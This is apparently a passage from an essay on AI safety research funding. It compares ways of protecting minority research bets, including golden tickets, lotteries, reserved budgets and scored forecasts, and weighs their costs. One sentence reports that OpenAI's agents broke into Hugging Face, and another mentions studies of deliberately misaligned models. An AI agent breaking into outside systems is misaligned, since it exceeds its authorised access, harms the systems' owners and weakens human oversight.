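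The complaint that theory lacks money is now partly out of date. In July 2026, Coefficient announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at UK AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how many people it hires and how much computing it needs. The grant is for theory and rigorous experiments, and is four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on all 21 areas in its 2025 call. Resolution's main argument is that AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, so a small team can do much more than before. If that argument persuaded Coefficient, the grant came about because the technology changed, after years of complaints about neglected theory had failed to bring in such funding.

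The grant might still crowd out other theoretical research. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits offer, and several lines of theoretical work have fewer than ten people, so losing two or three could end one. Resolution plans to give a small part of the money to outside researchers. Other grants in the field are far smaller. A fund for research on corrigible AI, for example, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

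### Telling the causes apart

Company incentives, funders' preferences, ease of publication and expert opinion all favour evaluating and monitoring AI systems. Companies need to test products before releasing them, Open Philanthropy was already paying for benchmarks, and a good test can become a paper within months. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the popularity of evaluation about what the experts' lists contributed.

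Interpretability is a more informative case. The survey's respondents ranked detailed work on networks low, and Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, but researchers kept publishing on both. Free tools, leading companies' interest and the chance of a quick paper apparently influenced researchers more than the panel's and funder's preferences did, at least in the short run. With Resolution, one funder, Coefficient, moved more money into theory than any ranking had recommended. It confirmed the grant six weeks after the initial conversation, and it normally needs only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. Such decisions depend on a few grant-makers' judgement, regardless of what the rest of the field thinks.

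Company incentives are hard to isolate because firms don't publish everything they do. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found little or nothing on interactions between multiple AI systems, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, or designs that are safe from the start. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in these areas. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, so the prediction was partly wrong.

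Research on interacting AI systems is now a less clean test of whether expert lists affect where money and researchers go. Companies had published little on the topic, the survey's respondents rated it highly, and Schmidt Sciences and its partners then offered money for it. If it had grown faster than other topics that companies neglect, that would have suggested the agendas deserved some of the credit. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the funding call was still open, which gave funders good reason to pay for this research even if no expert had listed it.

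## Ways to run an exercise that keep minority bets alive

Organisers can publish a shared list of priorities and still leave room for ideas that most of the panel dislikes. Funders have tried several methods for doing this, mostly when reviewing grants, so a panel that ranks whole topics would have to adapt those methods.

### Publishing the disagreement

The cheapest change is to print the spread of marks beside the average. Suppose five experts mark two proposals out of 5:

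| | Marks | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Proposal B | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Two proposals, A and B, can get the same average mark even if nobody is keen on A and two raters think B is excellent. A funder who sees the individual marks can spot this and ask those two raters why. O'Brien and colleagues published the spread of ratings for each area in their survey. Without it, outsiders couldn't have known that raters disagreed about provably safe AI.

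Written dissents also record why people disagree. The NIH allowed its consensus panels to record minority opinions, but they had done so only twice by 1990, when the Institute of Medicine's *Consensus Development at the NIH* reviewed the programme. Critics had complained that the conferences submerged minority views. The Institute of Medicine recommended that panels include well-reasoned minority opinions in their statements and note when there were none. The second recommendation may matter more, because a chair has to ask whether anyone dissents before writing that nobody did. The committee developed this advice at a one-day meeting and in later calls, so it is based on experience, not a trial. In a small field, readers may also guess who wrote a dissent, which could discourage some people from writing one.

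Funders can also give a second look to proposals that divide reviewers. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests hiding reviewers' comments from one another, then funding some proposals that get both high and low ratings. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a weaker version in 1000 Ideas, a programme of small grants for speculative research. Two board members mark each application from 1 to 5, and those averaging about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. Applications with a lower average but marks more than two points apart, such as a 5 and a 2, form a separate group, which held about 10 of some 220 applications in one recent call. But jury members review that group, like all the other low-scoring applications, only if they want to, according to *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026).

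### Letting one person decide

A *golden ticket* lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, uses it in its Villum Experiment programme. Three panel members mark each anonymous application independently, and a reviewer can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets such a vote (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025).

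*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes a trade-off in the timing of the vote. Reviewers who vote before seeing their colleagues' opinions may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who vote after the discussion can rescue a proposal that is about to lose, but may be reluctant to do so once they know that everyone else dislikes it.

Few proposals win only because of a ticket, so Feliciani expects that measuring the effect will take many years. The research on Villum Experiment so far does not show whether the tickets led to better science. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 grant holders about what the funding was like. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* examines fairness and attributes the gap between men's and women's success rates mainly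 to differences in field and experience.

Golden tickets are spreading anyway. According to COSSA's *White House Issues 'Golden Age of Science' Report and 2028 Research Priorities*, a White House report recommended them for American agencies in July 2026, and part of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of basic research, is already testing them.

Organisers who rank topics would have to limit the number of tickets, each of which lets a respondent add one area to the priority list. If all 53 respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had held a ticket, they could have put about half of the 105 areas on the list. Giving tickets to five respondents chosen at random would keep the list short.

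Some agencies let a programme director choose every project. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, an American agency for energy technology. Outside reviewers score its proposals, but directors don't have to follow the scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent would not have been funded if the agency had ranked proposals by average score.

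Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly. When Goldstein and Kearney compared proposals using only their best and worst marks, each extra point on the best mark raised the chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while the worst mark made almost no difference. The effect of the best mark fell to about 6 percentage points when they also accounted for the median mark.

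The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and commercial activity. But with so few projects, the margin of error is wide. Their chance of publishing at least one paper could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points lower than the others' to 9 points higher. Projects whose worst mark was especially low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The study shows that directors can fund many disputed projects without an obvious early loss. It can't show that they chose better than reviewers would have, because nobody could observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have produced.

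Discretion brings variety only if enough people exercise it. In the study, ARPA-E's directors ran 33 separate programmes. They served three-year terms, so they had little reason to build a record of safe choices. Coefficient Giving's staff already have similar freedom in AI safety, but a few of them decide a large share of the field's independent funding. If they share a blind spot, giving them more discretion won't correct it.

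### Drawing lots above a quality line

In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. Reviewers then don't have to make fine distinctions that they can't justify and that may count against unusual work. In 1000 Ideas, the jury picks out the applications worth funding and recommends some of them for immediate support. The board then draws about the same number from the rest of that group, using sealed letters, and doesn't tell winners whether the jury or the draw selected them.

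Vingre and colleagues report that the lottery favoured researchers whose earlier papers combined fields in new ways. Among applications in the draw, the chance of winning was about 10 percentage points higher for each standard deviation on this measure. A fair draw can't favour anyone, so if these applicants won more often than others in the same pool, they were lucky or the statistical comparison was flawed. The evaluators call the result indicative because there were few draws.

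A more believable finding is that the same kind of applicant did slightly worse, by about 2 points, when people made the decision. A lottery would remove that penalty from the last step but not from earlier ones. An idea that most reviewers score near the bottom would probably never reach the draw.

Other lotteries have produced little evidence about scientific results. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, uses this lottery as a randomised trial, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Because the trial compares winners with losers, it tests how a grant affects a researcher's output, not whether a lottery chooses better research than a panel.

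The British Academy has used a lottery to award research grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Interim results reported in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) showed many more scholars from ethnic minorities applying and winning. The Academy extended the trial that year, and its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026) still lists the lottery among the Academy's innovations. The interim results do not cover what the funded research discovered.

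Funders also lose some goodwill when they use lotteries. In the Austrian survey, 81 per cent of winners but only 57 per cent of unsuccessful applicants found the lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas. About half of the unsuccessful group thought lotteries raised the risk of funding poor projects.

### Setting money aside

A funder can also reserve a fixed share of its budget for work outside the agreed list. The funder needs a different way to choose these projects, since a panel that used the same averages would probably fund the topics that just missed the list.

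1000 Ideas, a reserve of this kind, awards about 20 grants in a typical call, compared with about 300 a year in FWF's main programme. More than half of the winners who answered the survey said they would not have carried out their project without it. Winners' later papers combined fields in new ways more often than those of unsuccessful applicants. Their projects had no clear advantage over main-programme projects in citations or patents, but their citation results varied more, as a funder would expect from riskier research. It is too early to tell whether any of the projects led to a breakthrough.

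About a fifth of the winners said their original approach had failed. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that most winners still had no trouble publishing. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) limits the damage to careers by refusing to pay for doctoral students and requiring project leaders to hold at least a half-time research post. An AI safety funder that copied the half-time requirement would exclude independent researchers, who may have the most unusual ideas.

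Reserves can shrink or drift from their purpose. FWF cancelled the 2023 call because it lacked the money, and says its planned improvements depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029. In the United States, the NIH has a separate exploratory grant, the R21. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni note in a paper for Brookings (2023) that new faculty can use it to strengthen their first application for a standard grant, and that its success rate is slightly lower than the standard grant's. Unless a funder checks what it is paying for, a reserve can end up funding ordinary research.

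### Predictions that somebody can score

Dissenters rarely get credit for being right, because most exercises don't record who predicted what. Organisers could ask each panellist for the probability that a topic will reach a specific result by a given date with a given amount of funding. An outsider would later compute each panellist's *Brier score*, where lower is better, by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

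Suppose one expert gives an unpopular idea a 60 per cent chance of success and the others give it 10 per cent. If the idea succeeds, the dissenter gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the others get 0.81, where lower is better. If it fails, the dissenter gets 0.36 and the others get 0.01. One result proves little, but scores on 30 topics would start to show whose dissent deserves funding.

The main difficulty is that nobody can score a topic that never gets the stated funding. A funder would have to support a few low-rated topics, perhaps chosen at random, to find out whether the panel was right about them. Experts might also propose easy targets to protect their scores.

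Some funders are moving towards public evaluation. In 2026, after the White House report, NSF announced that a new office would assess its initiatives, expand those that work and retire those that don't. The plan covers funding programmes and doesn't ask experts to register predictions. The 2006 nanotechnology agenda came closer to doing that because it had deadlines, but two of its own authors scored it.

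### Who should rate what

Specialists know the most about a topic but may also be biased in its favor. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the evaluator's papers, then followed the funded projects for at least five years.

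Only specialists' marks predicted which projects would later do well in publications and citations. But specialists were accurate mainly when they disliked a proposal. They made large errors when they gave top marks, because they tended to overrate work in their own field. Evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on decisions but predicted no better.

Replacing specialists with generalists would therefore lose the best information. A mixed panel could take specialists' low marks seriously and have someone from a neighbouring field question their highest ones. In a ranking of topics, specialists could judge tractability while people from several fields judged importance. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents rated both importance and tractability, and only in categories they had picked.

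These results raise a problem for golden tickets, which rely on one reviewer's top mark. If that reviewer is a specialist, Franzoni and colleagues found that kind of mark the least reliable. This is a reason to use golden tickets for small grants that test an idea before anyone spends more on it.

### Whether safety funders can afford the failures

If AI safety researchers all agree on the wrong approach, they will fail, and they may not find out until they have used all their resources on it. This is a reason to keep some people on long shots, despite the objection that researchers may have only a few years and can't spare anyone, whereas a medical funder can waste a fifth of its grants and try again.

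The earlier example of 20 researchers and two methods shows what a small reserve would cost. The table shows what happens if the field reserves a tenth of its people, two researchers, for method B:

| What is true of the methods | All 20 on A | 18 on A and 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| B is half as promising as A | 0.589 | 0.625 |
| B is worthless | 0.589 | 0.584 |
| A is worthless, and B is as in the first row | 0 | 0.099 |

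The reserve lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point if the panel was right to dismiss B, and gives the field about a one in ten chance of success if the panel was wrong about A. But with only a tenth of the time, the reserve lowers the chance of success from 0.198 to 0.191 even when B is half as promising. The objection is therefore strongest when time is very short and the panel has good reason to trust its favourite. Otherwise, a small reserve protects against a mistake by the panel while only slightly lowering the chance of success if the panel is right.

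AI systems that carry out research could further reduce the cost of keeping minority bets alive. Resolution made a similar claim for its theoretical work, but it was a grant recipient arguing for its own plan, and its argument includes no measurement of the cost of trying many directions.

If the claim is right, the gain could be large. Suppose each long shot costs $200,000 to try and has a 3 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. A $2 million budget then pays for ten attempts, with a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. If AI agents cut the cost to $20,000, the same budget pays for 100 attempts and the chance rises to 95 per cent. The field would then need less agreement about what to try, but more skilled people to check which of the 100 results were real.
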